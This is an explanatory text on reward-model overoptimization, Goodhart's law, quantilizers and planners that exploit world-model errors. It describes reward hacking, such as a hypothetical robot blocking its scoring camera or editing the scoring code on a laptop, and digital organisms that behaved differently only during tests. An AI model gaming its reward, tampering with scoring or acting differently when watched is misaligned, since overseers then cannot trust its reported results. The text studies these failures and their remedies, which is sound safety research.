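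The simplest form of search-and-select is best-of-N, which draws N candidates independently from a generator and keeps the one with the highest score. Researchers often measure its selection pressure by how far the winners' distribution π lies from the generator's own distribution π₀, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π₀(y)).

It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as selection makes unlikely outputs more common. For best-of-N it has a simple formula. Let u be the fraction of the generator's outputs that score below a candidate. For an ordinary candidate, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The highest of N such values has density N·u^(N−1), and the average of log u under that density is −1/N. The divergence is therefore

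log N + (N − 1) · (−1/N) = log N − (N − 1)/N.

With natural logarithms, this is 3.6 for the best of 100 and 8.2 for the best of 10,000, so the distance grows slowly with the number of candidates.

The formula is only an upper limit, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, though many papers had treated it as exact. If a generator has just two equally likely outputs, selection can at most double the probability of the better one, so the distance never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, however large N is. The formula is nearly exact when the generator is unlikely to produce the same output twice among the N candidates.

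Training methods often limit the KL divergence to keep a model close to its starting point. Kwa and colleagues proved that this limit doesn't protect against heavy-tailed errors. In the example above, the chance of an error over 1,000 is one in a billion. If training raised that chance to 1% and left the model's behavior otherwise unchanged, its average score would rise by more than 10, but its answers would be no more valuable. The KL divergence from the original model would be only about 0.15, less than the 0.19 from choosing the better of two candidates.

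### Overoptimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true value changes as selection gets stronger. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in such numbers, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its preferences, selected answers using a proxy, and checked the winners' gold scores. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores followed

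R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-N and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

α describes the initial gain and β the damage that builds up later. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

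The box-clearing search can produce a similar peak. Suppose one controller in 1,000 blocks the camera, the best of 100 honest controllers clears five boxes, and the best of 1,000 clears seven. With 100 candidates, there is a 90% chance that none blocks the camera, so the winner clears 4.5 boxes on average. With 1,000, that chance falls to 37% and the average to 2.6. With 10,000, the winner almost certainly blocks the camera and clears no boxes, even though it scores ten points.

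Larger proxy models and more training data improved the gold scores, and larger answering models did not overoptimize more. Reinforcement learning produced a much larger KL divergence from the original model than best-of-N did for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare selection pressure between methods. Adding a KL penalty had about the same effect on gold scores as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

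These experiments used models from the GPT-3 family. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended them to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It found that overoptimization still occurs in these methods and that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits them.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one by treating the task as a choice among normally distributed values. If M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the limit on KL divergence, the gain in true value cannot exceed

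σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2cM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true values and c is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, more optimization cannot raise this limit and risks exploiting the proxy. The useful amount of selection therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data.

They tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score and log M explained 99.0%, so that result barely distinguishes the two. Both fit far better than √M, which explained 80.3%. In all these experiments, another model supplied the "true" value, so they don't measure any gap between that model and what people want.

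### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, divide the ways a measure can fail under pressure into four forms.

| Form | Why score and goal separate | Example | Where it arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The score contains noise, and selection favours lucky noise | Probe designs that won through lucky training runs | Selection |
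| Extremal | Very high scores come from unusual cases, where the score no longer follows the goal | Strange prompts that fooled a classifier | Selection |
| Causal | Acting on the world changes the link between score and goal | Windmills that slow the wind they were meant to use | Control |
| Adversarial | Another agent with different goals responds to the measure | People who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones | Either, if such an agent is present |

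The first two forms arise from selection alone, so they affect a planner's imagined plans as much as a search's real candidates. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional form as the easiest to beat, because Bayesian corrections like the one above can correct for it. The extremal form is harder to anticipate, since the score may work well on all typical cases and fail only once optimization has moved beyond them. Gao and colleagues think the extremal form caused most of the decline in their curves.

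Causal failures require an intervention, so they are typical of control. A planner that blocks the camera, for example, intervenes on the measurement itself. If a search keeps a controller that happens to block the camera, the failure is better described as extremal, because selection has reached a region where the camera image no longer matches the floor. A search can also have causal failures if its trials change an environment they share, as when one program deleted the answer files that its whole generation used.

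The adversarial form requires something with goals of its own. Charles Ofria's digital organisms came close by copying themselves slowly only during the test, but none of them was trying to defeat it. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak for adversarial behaviour and warned that their curves might not hold for more capable ones.

### Quantilizers

One response is to select less strongly. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents Jessica Taylor's proposal for this, the quantilizer. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions that people consider reasonably safe, such as actions copied from humans. It ranks these actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, which is the top 10% when q = 0.1.

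This makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as before. If c(a) is the harm from action a, and no action has negative harm, then

E_quantilizer[c] ≤ (1/q) · E_base[c].

With q = 0.1, a quantilizer's expected harm is at most ten times that of the base distribution, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. If one controller in 1,000 blocks the camera, the quantilizer picks such a controller about 1% of the time, while best-of-1,000 picks one 63% of the time.

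A quantilizer achieves less than picking the top scorer from a large pool. In the example with normal errors of equal variance, a candidate from the top 10% has an average true value of 1.24, compared with 1.77 for the best of 100 and 2.72 for the best of 10,000. Best-of-10 has the same tenfold limit on harm but averages only 1.09. This fits a result in the LessWrong post *When to use quantilization*, that a quantilizer gets the highest expected score of any method with the same limit on how much more likely it can make an action.

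The same limit can also make discovery less likely. If the generator finds a correct proof once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will choose one at most once in 100,000 selections, however good the verifier is. The guarantee also depends on a safe base distribution, and it weakens quickly over repeated choices. A planner that applied q = 0.1 separately to each of 12 moves could make a harmful sequence up to 10¹² times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Ranking whole sequences and choosing once would limit the factor to ten.

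### Pressure before the first real trial

These formulas apply to both real and imagined trials, but imagined trials are usually much faster. Running a million controllers for one minute each in the box-clearing search would take almost two years. A world model that took a ten-thousandth of a second per plan could compare a million plans in under two minutes.

A planner can therefore apply heavy selection pressure before its first move, and that pressure magnifies errors in its world model as well as in the score. Even Pandya's small planner, which compared only 256 sequences at a time, performed far worse than it predicted.

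A search with a fast software evaluator can apply as much selection pressure as a planner, but it actually runs its candidates. When the trials are physical, the owner can watch the first 100 controllers, notice that one has blocked the camera, and stop the search. A planner could take only a fraction of a second to pass the point where more selection does harm, and the owner would see nothing wrong until the robot raised its arm towards the lens.

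## How planners work and how they exploit errors in their world models

A planner may compare a million plans before it moves, but comparing them does harm only if some part of its forecast is wrong. The parts that can be wrong depend on the planner's design. Some planners use exact rules, some use a learned model before every move, and others use a learned model only during training.

### Tree search with known rules

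Programmers write the rules of chess into a chess program, so it doesn't have to learn what happens when a bishop moves. The program lists the legal moves in the current position, then the opponent's replies to each move, and so on, which produces a tree of future positions. With about 30 legal moves per position, three moves by each side lead to roughly 700 million positions. The program therefore has to stop somewhere and estimate how good the last positions are.

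It then works backwards. Suppose move A allows two replies, after which the program estimates its chances of winning at 0.6 and 0.3. The opponent will presumably choose the second reply, so A is worth 0.3. If the replies to move B leave chances of 0.5 and 0.4, B is worth 0.4, and the program plays it.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017 for chess, shogi and Go, explores the tree more selectively. At each position it follows the move with the highest value of

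Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n).

Q is the average estimate from earlier visits to the move, n is the number of those visits, and N is the number of visits to all moves from that position. P is the probability that a neural network assigns to the move in advance, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves that look promising but the search has rarely tried. When the search reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the program updates the averages along the path. After many such passes, the program plays the move it visited most.

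A chess program's search tree contains exactly the positions that the moves would produce, so there is no model error to exploit. The value estimates can still be wrong, and the search favours moves whose estimates are too high. For example, a program that searches six moves ahead may find that it loses its queen on the sixth. If sacrificing a pawn delays the loss until the seventh, the queen is still on the board in the last position the program examines, so the program evaluates the sacrifice as if it had saved the queen. Chess programmers call this the horizon effect.

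Few practical tasks have exact rules. Even for board games, DeepMind's later system MuZero searched with a learned model, so both its predictions and its value estimates could be wrong.

### Sampling action sequences and replanning

Pandya's block-pushing system, which replans after every move, uses model predictive control, a method that engineers developed for industrial processes in the 1970s. The system samples one round of candidate sequences per move, but many planners use several rounds.

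TD-MPC2, a system for controlling simulated robots, draws 512 sequences in each of six rounds. The sequences are only three actions long. The world model predicts their results, and the planner gives each one the score

J = r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + γ²r̂₂ + γ³q̂,

where r̂₀ to r̂₂ are the predicted rewards and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. The last term, q̂, is an estimate of all the reward that will follow. After each round, the planner moves the centre of its sampling towards the 64 best sequences and adjusts the spread. Each round therefore starts from the winners of the previous one, and the selection is stronger than 512 candidates would suggest.

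This takes 512 × 6 × 3 = 9,216 predictions per move. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) reduced the number to 15 by using gradients. Its planner starts with five action sequences from a trained policy. It calculates how a small change to each action would affect the predicted score, then adjusts the actions to raise that score.

Both planners rely on the world model for a few steps and on the value estimate for everything after that. A three-step planner in a 1,000-step task therefore depends heavily on the value estimate.

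### Training a policy inside a learned model

Dreamer, a family of systems that Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2020, does most of this work before the agent has to act. In the version that Spieler and Behnke tested, training goes as follows:

1. The agent acts at random for five episodes, and the system records what it observes, does and earns.
2. The world model learns to predict the recorded observations and rewards.
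3. Starting from recorded situations, the policy acts inside the world model for 15 imagined steps.
4. The system adjusts the policy to raise the predicted rewards and values, and adjusts the value estimates to match the imagined results.
5. After 100 rounds of steps 2 to 4, the agent acts in the real environment for one episode, with some random noise in its actions. The new recording joins the old ones, and the process repeats.

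After training, the policy usually runs without the world model. It reacts to each observation without predicting what will happen, so it keeps any behavior it learned by exploiting the model's errors.

| Design | What predicts the next state | What scores the end of a plan | When real results can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search with known rules | Exact rules | Estimated value | After the opponent's real reply |
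| Model predictive control | Usually a learned model | Predicted rewards and estimated value | After every move |
| Dreamer | A learned model, in training only | Predicted rewards and estimated value | When training adds new recordings |

### An agent trained in its own dream

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) contains the best-known early demonstration of model exploitation. It used a task from the video game Doom in which the agent has to dodge fireballs thrown by monsters across a room. The agent's score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100, or about a minute. An average above 750 counted as solving the task.

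Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played at random. They trained one neural network to compress each picture into 64 numbers, and a second to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. Together, the networks formed a playable imitation of the game, which the researchers called a dream. The controller was a simple formula with 1,088 adjustable numbers. To find good values for them, the researchers used search-and-select with the world model as the evaluator, running an evolutionary algorithm entirely within the dream.

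In early experiments, the search found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting. If a fireball began to form anyway, the agent could move in a way that made the fireball vanish. Neither was possible in the real game. The controller also received the predicting network's internal state, which made such tricks easier to find. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

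To remedy this, the researchers added randomness. The second network predicted a range of possible next pictures, and a setting called temperature controlled how widely the dream sampled from that range. The researchers trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in 100 real games.

| Temperature | Score in the dream | Score in the real game | Dream minus real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 | 1,893 |
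| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 | 1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 | −21 |

The two controllers with nearly perfect dream scores did no better in the real environment than random play, which scored 210. Anyone choosing among the five by dream score would have picked the one with the lowest real score.

At low temperatures, the dream kept producing one kind of outcome, in which no fireball appeared whatever the agent did, so the controller didn't learn to dodge. At higher temperatures, the dream sometimes produced outcomes in which monsters fired. Randomness also made precise tricks unreliable, since a movement that removed a fireball in one version of the future might fail in the next. The controller did better with a strategy that worked across many versions, and the real game was similar enough to some of them for the strategy to work there too.

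The score at temperature 1.30 suggests that too much noise made the dream so hard that the controller learned less, although its results in the real game also varied much less. The best temperature was not obvious from the dream scores, so Ha and Schmidhuber found it by testing in the real game, which is easy with Doom and harder with a real car.

### Why a large choice of policies makes exploitation almost unavoidable

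*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines exploitation as a model ranking two policies in the opposite order from their true ranking. Its main theorem applies to any set that contains some policy and every policy whose action probabilities differ only slightly from it. An imperfect model must reverse the ranking of at least one pair in such a set, unless it ranks all the policies correctly or every policy has the same value in the model or in reality, which leaves no ranking to reverse.

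The proof compares the direction of change that most increases a policy's real value with the direction that most increases its predicted value. If the two directions agree at every policy, real and predicted value rank policies in the same order. If they differ at any policy, some small change makes that policy better in the model but worse in reality, and the policies before and after that change are a reversed pair.

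The theorem still holds when only the set of all policies within a fixed margin of the best is considered, however narrow the margin, or only policies that are almost deterministic. But the two policies in a reversed pair may differ by a trivial amount, and the theorem does not imply that a planner will choose the worse one. The proof also assumes finite numbers of states and actions, which excludes most robots unless engineers divide their movements into steps.

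The paper's link between model exploitation and reward hacking rests on a short construction. Let F(π) be a list of how often policy π visits each combination of state and action in the real world, with later visits counting for less. If the model wrongly prefers π′ to π, define a new reward as

R′ = F(π′) − F(π).

R′ rewards whatever π′ does more often than π. Under R′, the value of π′ exceeds that of π by the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. This sum is always positive, so R′ ranks the two policies in the same wrong order as the model. The earlier example of the two buttons showed that the reverse construction is not always possible.

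A planner that compares 256 sequences chooses from a finite set, which the main theorem does not cover. Joar Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that, apart from some special cases, a reward function over a finite set of options always has a simplified version that treats some of the options as ties but never reverses a ranking. A designer could in principle use this version safely.

No such guarantee exists for world models. The paper gives an example with two states and three policies, in which every possible world model ranks the policies the same way. No exploitation can occur there, but neither can a harmless simplification of the kind that Skalse and colleagues guarantee. The example shows only that their theorem does not carry over, and finding conditions that would make a finite set of policies safe is still an open problem. A small set is not safe in itself, since the faulty model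 in the box-clearing task ranked just two policies in the wrong order.

### The safe horizon

Small reversals may not matter, so the paper also defines exploitation with a tolerance ε. It counts a reversal only if one policy is better in reality by more than ε and the other is better in the model by more than ε. A planner can avoid this kind of exploitation by planning over a short enough period.

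Suppose a robot earns one point for every box it lifts and can use either of two grips. Grip A never jams, while Grip B has a 1% chance of jamming on each lift, and a jam ends the robot's work for good. The world model swaps the two grips' jam rates, so its predicted chance of a jam on any single lift is off by only one percentage point.

Let h be the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many future lifts count towards the plan. A grip that never jams is worth h points. A grip that jams with probability δ is worth

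h / (1 + (h − 1)δ).

The planner chooses grip B at every horizon longer than one lift, but the cost of the mistake depends on the horizon:

| Effective horizon | Predicted value of grip B | Real value of grip B | Loss from not choosing grip A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| 101 | 101 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| 1,001 | 1,001 | 91 | 910 |

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that no model with an error of δ can do worse than this. Here δ is the largest difference between the model's probability and the real probability of any event following any action. If the reward per step lies between 0 and 1, no reversal can exceed ε as long as the effective horizon is at most

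H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the safe horizon is (2 + √400)/2 = 11, which matches the first row of the table. Reducing the error to 0.0001 extends it to 101. A model that is 100 times more accurate therefore allows planning only about nine times as far ahead.

The formula describes the worst case, and most models do better. The paper compares two faulty models of the same three-state problem at an effective horizon of 10. One has an error of 0.81 and a largest reversal of 0.66 points, while the other has a smaller error, 0.64, but a larger reversal, 4.35 points. The limits for the two are 8.79 and 8.52, respectively. The size of a model's errors is thus a poor guide to how exploitable it is, because exploitability depends on whether the errors change the ranking. Using the formula also requires knowing δ, and knowing the real probabilities that precisely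 would leave little need for the learned model.

### What recent planners do in practice

The gap between prediction and result is not always as large as it was in Pandya's system. Spieler and Behnke measured it on one task, in which a simulated pendulum with two joints has to swing upright. The predicted and actual rewards differed only slightly over ten test episodes for each of three training runs. Spieler and Behnke suggest that the difference was small because the prediction horizon was short and replanning corrected some of the errors. They warn that models of other tasks may be less accurate.

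In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, Younger (2026) tested planners on a simulated robot that had to drive to a series of goals without touching any hazards. The first contact ended the episode. The world models learned only from existing recordings. Every planner predicted about two points more than it earned. This is a large error, since most planners earned between about 0.4 and 2.6 points per episode on average. Part of the error came from the value estimate, which Younger trained to reflect the better actions in the recordings rather than the average ones.

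The study also tested whether planners that use gradients exploit the model more than planners that sample. It is reasonable to expect this because a gradient points directly towards higher predictions, including false ones. Younger's gradient planner repeatedly solved a simplified version of the problem close to its current plan.

| Planning horizon | Overprediction across all planners, in points |
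|---|---|
| 10 steps | 2.05 to 2.19 |
| 20 steps | 2.20 to 2.44 |
| 30 steps | 2.41 to 2.56 |

A planner's starting point seems to matter more than whether it uses gradients, at least on these two tasks. When the gradient planner started from a plan found by sampling, it was no more optimistic than the samplers, and the small differences could easily be chance. When it started from its own previous plan, it was the most optimistic planner at 20 and 30 steps, though not at 10. It also hit hazards in 58% of episodes in the main comparison, compared with 21% when it started from a sampled plan.

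Missed grasps like those in the box-clearing example have also occurred in a real system. In a third study, *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, Sommer and Schilling (2026) trained a neural network called RP1 to improve plans by using a world model. In one task, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a cube and move it. When they examined the failures, they found that one world model predicted that the cube would attach to the arm even when the gripper had missed it.

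RP1 used only nine predicted sequences per decision, while a standard sampling planner in the same comparison used 9,000. But RP1's training had already applied selection pressure by adjusting the network, over many imagined plans, to produce whatever the world model scored well.

Sommer and Schilling then ran the planner, recorded what happened, including the failures, and trained both the world model and the planner further. Success rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with one world model, which removed about a third of the failures, and from 85.3% to 93.3% with another, which removed just over half. False grasps became much rarer, but the researchers could not say when such errors would return.

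### Remedies and their costs

Retraining on failures corrects the model in the situations where the planner uses it, but the failures have to happen first. That is acceptable when a simulated arm misses a cube, but not when a vehicle runs off the road at a bend. Most other remedies try to keep the planner away from model errors that nobody has found yet.

**Ensembles.** Engineers can train several models on the same data from different random starting points. The models' predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and differ where data are sparse, so disagreement is a sign that the predictions may be unreliable. Training and running several models takes more computing power, and the models can still share a mistake. Five models trained on recordings in which nearly every grasp succeeded would probably all predict that a hasty grasp will work.

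**Penalties for uncertainty.** A planner can subtract points from plans about which an ensemble disagrees. Spieler and Behnke used five value estimates and subtracted λu at each step, where λ = 0.01 and

u = (average of the estimates) × (standard deviation of the estimates).

The penalty steers the planner away from situations where its predictions are uncertain, some of which may contain the best plans. Adding it to TD-MPC2 made almost no difference on one group of eight tasks, but on a task where a humanoid robot reaches for a point, the average score fell from 5,037 to 399. With BMPC, a related planner, the same penalty raised the score on a balancing task from 489 to 778 but lowered it on the reaching task from 4,125 to 2,279. Each figure comes from only three training runs. One possible explanation is that u grows with the square of the scores, so a penalty that suits a task worth hundreds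 of points is too large for one worth thousands.

**Short horizons.** Planning fewer steps ahead gives errors less time to build up, but the planner may miss later consequences. In Spieler and Behnke's comparison, an earlier method that looked only one step ahead did worse than the trained policy alone on three of four tasks. A value estimate can stand in for the missing steps, but the planner then relies more on that estimate, which may have its own errors. In Younger's study, overprediction grew with the horizon, yet the planners also hit fewer hazards at longer horizons. Younger trained a separate world model for each horizon, so the cause could be either the horizon or the model.

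**Replanning.** Planning again after every move replaces the predicted state with the real one, which stops small errors from accumulating. It can't correct a mistake the model makes every time, or undo a move that has already done damage. Younger's planners replanned at every step, but in the main comparison the sampling-based ones still hit a hazard in a fifth to a quarter of episodes. Replanning also takes time. The gradient planner with a sampled start needed 0.4 to 0.7 seconds per step at the shortest horizon and up to 3.6 seconds at the longest, which is too slow for many robots.

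**Human judgement of imagined events.** *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes correcting the world model before a plan is carried out. A person sees two imagined sequences and chooses the more realistic one. If the person chose the more successful one instead, they might reward an error in the model, such as an agent reaching the goal of a maze sooner by passing through a wall.

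The method trains the world model to give the chosen sequence a higher probability. If ℓ(σ) is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to sequence σ, the model's predicted chance that a person prefers σ₀ to σ₁ is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(ℓ(σ₀) − ℓ(σ₁))).

Training adjusts the model until these chances fit the choices people made. To avoid wasting judgements, RENEW mostly collects them for situations where an ensemble's predictions differ.

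On mazes of 10 by 10 squares, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correct predictions from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the situations were chosen at random. However, a program that knew the correct answers made these comparisons, and real people might make mistakes or overlook subtle errors. Comparisons also carry little information, so training a model from scratch took about a million of them to reach the accuracy that 1,000 recorded moves could provide.

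### When the error becomes visible

When a planner exploits errors in its world model, its predicted score differs from its actual score, as with the hasty grasps. An error in the objective, such as awarding points for a blocked camera, does not cause this difference.

The gap between prediction and result usually appears only after the robot has carried out the plan, and sometimes long after. Grip B jams once in 100 lifts on average, so it has a 61% chance of working for the first 50, with every prediction matching the result. The first mismatch is the jam that ends the robot's work. With a policy trained as in Dreamer, there may be no prediction to compare with the result unless engineers keep the world model running alongside the policy.

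Some warnings come earlier. Younger's world models included a safety check that estimated the distance to the nearest hazard. Between 93% and 98% of collisions came shortly after a plan that had failed this check. The planner carried out these plans because it had found nothing safer and had no emergency procedure. In most of these cases, the model had predicted the danger correctly. An operator could have stopped the robot at each warning, but only about one warning in 30 came within ten steps of a collision, so most stops would have been unnecessary.

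The collisions without a warning are closer to model exploitation, because the model rated the plan as safe. The gradient planner with a sampled start had 12 of these in 720 episodes. Comparing predictions with results could have revealed them only after the robot had hit something. A simulator can reset the robot after a collision, but no reset was possible in a case Bhamidipaty and colleagues mention, in which a robotaxi failed to model a pedestrian trapped underneath it and kept driving.

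## How planners exploit the objectives they are given

A perfect world model would have prevented the box-clearing robot's missed grasps but not the camera trick. When a planner's predictions are accurate but its objective is wrong, better planning produces more of the unwanted outcome.

### Planning with a score learned from people

When engineers cannot write a formula for what they want from a robot, they can train a neural network on people's choices between pairs of recordings, as OpenAI did for the backflip. A planner then searches for the actions that this network, the scorer, rates highest. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) measured what happens as such a planner searches harder. Their planner used the exact simulator as its world model, which rules out model exploitation.

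In two of their tasks, simulated robots called HalfCheetah and Hopper had to run forwards, and crowd workers had compared 2,000 pairs of recordings for each robot. In three others, a robot arm had to open a drawer, slide a plate or open a window, and a program imitating noisy human choices made the comparisons. The two researchers also compared several hundred drawer and plate recordings themselves.

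The planner starts from a cloned policy, which imitates recorded behaviour. At each step it takes this policy's plan for the next 20 moves, makes 256 randomly altered copies, and predicts and scores the result of each. It then averages the copies, giving copy i a weight proportional to

exp(Ĵᵢ / λ),

where Ĵᵢ is the copy's score, and carries out the first move of the average.

The temperature λ sets how strongly the average favours high scores. If one plan scores 0.1 more than another, it gets 1.03 times the weight at λ = 3 and about 22,000 times the weight at λ = 0.01. As λ approaches zero, the top plan takes all the weight, so the planner carries out the best-scoring plan, which is best-of-N with whole plans as the candidates. At very high λ, every plan counts equally and the planner does no searching.

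The table compares gentle search (λ = 3) with hard search (λ = 0.01). All figures are true scores, but the planner had access to the true score only in the last column.

| Task and labels | Cloned policy alone | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search using the true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, crowd workers | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, crowd workers | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
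| Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Plate, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

With human labels, hard search on the drawer task scored 76% lower than the cloned policy. It failed to open the drawer in all 20 runs, while the cloned policy opened it in all 10 of its runs. The scorer used in the failed runs had the highest accuracy on pairs held back from training, at 0.97; the lowest among the scorers was 0.75. On Hopper, performance got worse even with the true score, because the robot tended to fall at some point beyond the 20-move planning horizon.

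In the failed drawer runs, the arm made its pulling motion about 10 cm short of the handle. Bakshi and Bose traced the problem to 55 of the 300 pairs, for which the person had answered "can't tell". When they put all 300 pairs in their true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, and dropping 55 pairs at random gave the same result. When they instead dropped the 55 close pairs that the person couldn't judge, the drawer never opened, even with the rest in the true order. A planner that compares 256 slight variations of one plan must rank nearly equal outcomes correctly, and those are the hardest for people to judge.

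This did not show up in held-out accuracy. One drawer scorer ordered 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but its scores correlated at only 0.07 with the true results of the planner's proposals.

Harder search did not always lower the true score. On the window task, it raised the score from 295 without search to between 375 and 392. With 2,000 synthetic labels, it also stopped lowering the score on the drawer task, but on the plate task it still cut the score from 977 to 319. The experiments were all simulated, the scorers were small networks, and most settings had only ten runs. But harder search also cut the true score from 842 to 650 on the drawer task when the planner used a learned world model, while a planner that used the true score reached 1,013.

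An operator who watched only the learned score would have missed some of these failures. On the drawer with synthetic labels, the scorer's estimate for the whole episode rose as the true result fell. On the drawer with human labels, and on the plate, the estimate fell along with the true result. Bakshi and Bose suggest that in those cases the planner pursued plans that looked good at the time but no longer did once it replanned. So a gap between forecast and result can sometimes reveal a bad objective as well as a bad model.

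### How much improvement a planner can guarantee

Bakshi and Bose also worked out when a planner can be sure that its search helps. Let σ be the standard deviation of the scorer's errors across the planner's proposals. An error that affects every proposal equally does no harm, because it changes no weights. Let wᵢ be plan i's weight divided by an equal share, so that wᵢ = 2 means twice the average. The distance that the search moves away from equal weights is

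s = √[ (1/N) Σ (wᵢ − 1)² ].

It is 0 for no search and about 16 when the planner puts all its weight on the best of 256 plans. Compared with an average proposal,

true gain ≥ predicted gain − σ · s.

The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The difference between the predicted and true gains is the average of (wᵢ − 1) times plan i's error, measured from the mean error, so it cannot exceed the product of the two spreads, s and σ. The same inequality limits the predicted gain to s times the standard deviation of the scores. If the errors are spread at least as widely as the scores, then the right-hand side can never be positive, and no amount of searching can guarantee an improvement.

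Suppose the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. The best of 100 plans has a predicted gain of about 2.5, but the errors could reduce it by up to 0.5 × √99, or about 5, so the guaranteed gain is −2.5. For the best of 10,000 plans, the guaranteed gain is 3.85 − 50, or about −46. A gentle search that moves a distance of 0.4, by weighting each plan linearly by its score, has a predicted gain of 0.4 and a guaranteed gain of 0.2.

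These are worst cases, in which the errors line up exactly with the planner's choices. Bakshi and Bose checked 2,042 situations in which they knew the true spread of the errors. The search with the best guarantee never lost. Hard search gained more on average in 10 of 13 settings, but at its worst moment in each it lost between 1.6 and 8 standard deviations. A robot that makes 150 decisions in a row has many chances to suffer such a loss.

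### What the fixes cost

In practice nobody knows σ. Estimates based on the disagreement among several scorers were too low by a factor of up to 2.8, because scorers trained on the same labels share mistakes. Bakshi and Bose therefore ranked the two proposals in each of 100 pairs from the planner's own output, counted how many pairs the scorer ordered correctly, and used that count to set the temperature.

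| Method | HalfCheetah | Drawer, synthetic labels | Drawer, human labels | Plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard search, no fix | 262 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Penalty where five scorers disagree | 295 | 801 | 261 | 406 |
| Automatic temperature, no calibration | 521 | 650 | 262 | 662 |
| Temperature set from 100 ranked pairs | 357 | 840 | 852 | 959 |
| Cloned policy, no planner | 412 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |

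The calibrated planner completed every run on the drawer and the plate, which makes it the safest of the fixes. But it did worse than the cloned policy on all four of these settings, so turning the planner off would have given better results. Its main benefit was detecting that search would not help. It beat the cloned policy on Hopper, 539 to 502, but missed some of the available gain on the window task.

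The 100 calibration pairs also need to be ranked by someone who does not share the scorer's mistakes. The figures above rely on the simulator's true scores. When the person who had labelled the training pairs also ranked the calibration pairs, the planner relied too heavily on the scorer and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. When the other researcher ranked them, the planner barely searched and opened the drawer in every run.

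Better labels helped more than any change to the search. When Bakshi and Bose used half of their 500 labels on recordings of the planner itself, the score for hard search on the drawer rose from 504 to 834. Adding the penalty for disagreement raised it to 975, above the cloned policy. Labelling the planner's recordings, like retraining a world model on its failures, requires the planner to make its mistakes first.

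### Changing the scoring rule

These planners could not alter the scorer. But suppose the box-clearing robot can also reach the laptop that runs its scoring software, where one line of code awards one point per missing box. Whether the robot gains by editing that line depends on how its planner uses the score.

One possible planner reads the rule as it stands now and applies it to every future that it predicts. Another predicts the number that the laptop will eventually report. If Sₜ is the information that reaches the software at time t, Θₜ is the rule in force at that time, and Θₖ is the rule in force now, the two planners maximize

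Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ) for the present rule and

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ) for the score received.

| Plan | Value under the present rule | Predicted score received |
|---|---|---|
| Clear seven boxes | 7 | 7 |
| Change the rule to 100 points per box, then clear six | 6 | 600 |
| Block the camera | 10 | 10 |

Editing the laptop wastes time under the present rule, so only a planner that predicts the score it will receive would do it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) proves a general version of this using causal diagrams. An agent can gain from influencing something only if it lies on a path from the agent's actions to the quantity the agent maximizes. The future rule lies on such a path when the agent maximizes the score it will receive. Judging the future by the present rule removes the direct path.

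An indirect path may remain, because tomorrow's rule will determine what the robot does tomorrow. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that should collect diamonds but starts with a faulty rule that rewards rocks. The user corrects the rule if the agent walks past, and the agent can also change the rule directly by stepping on certain tiles.

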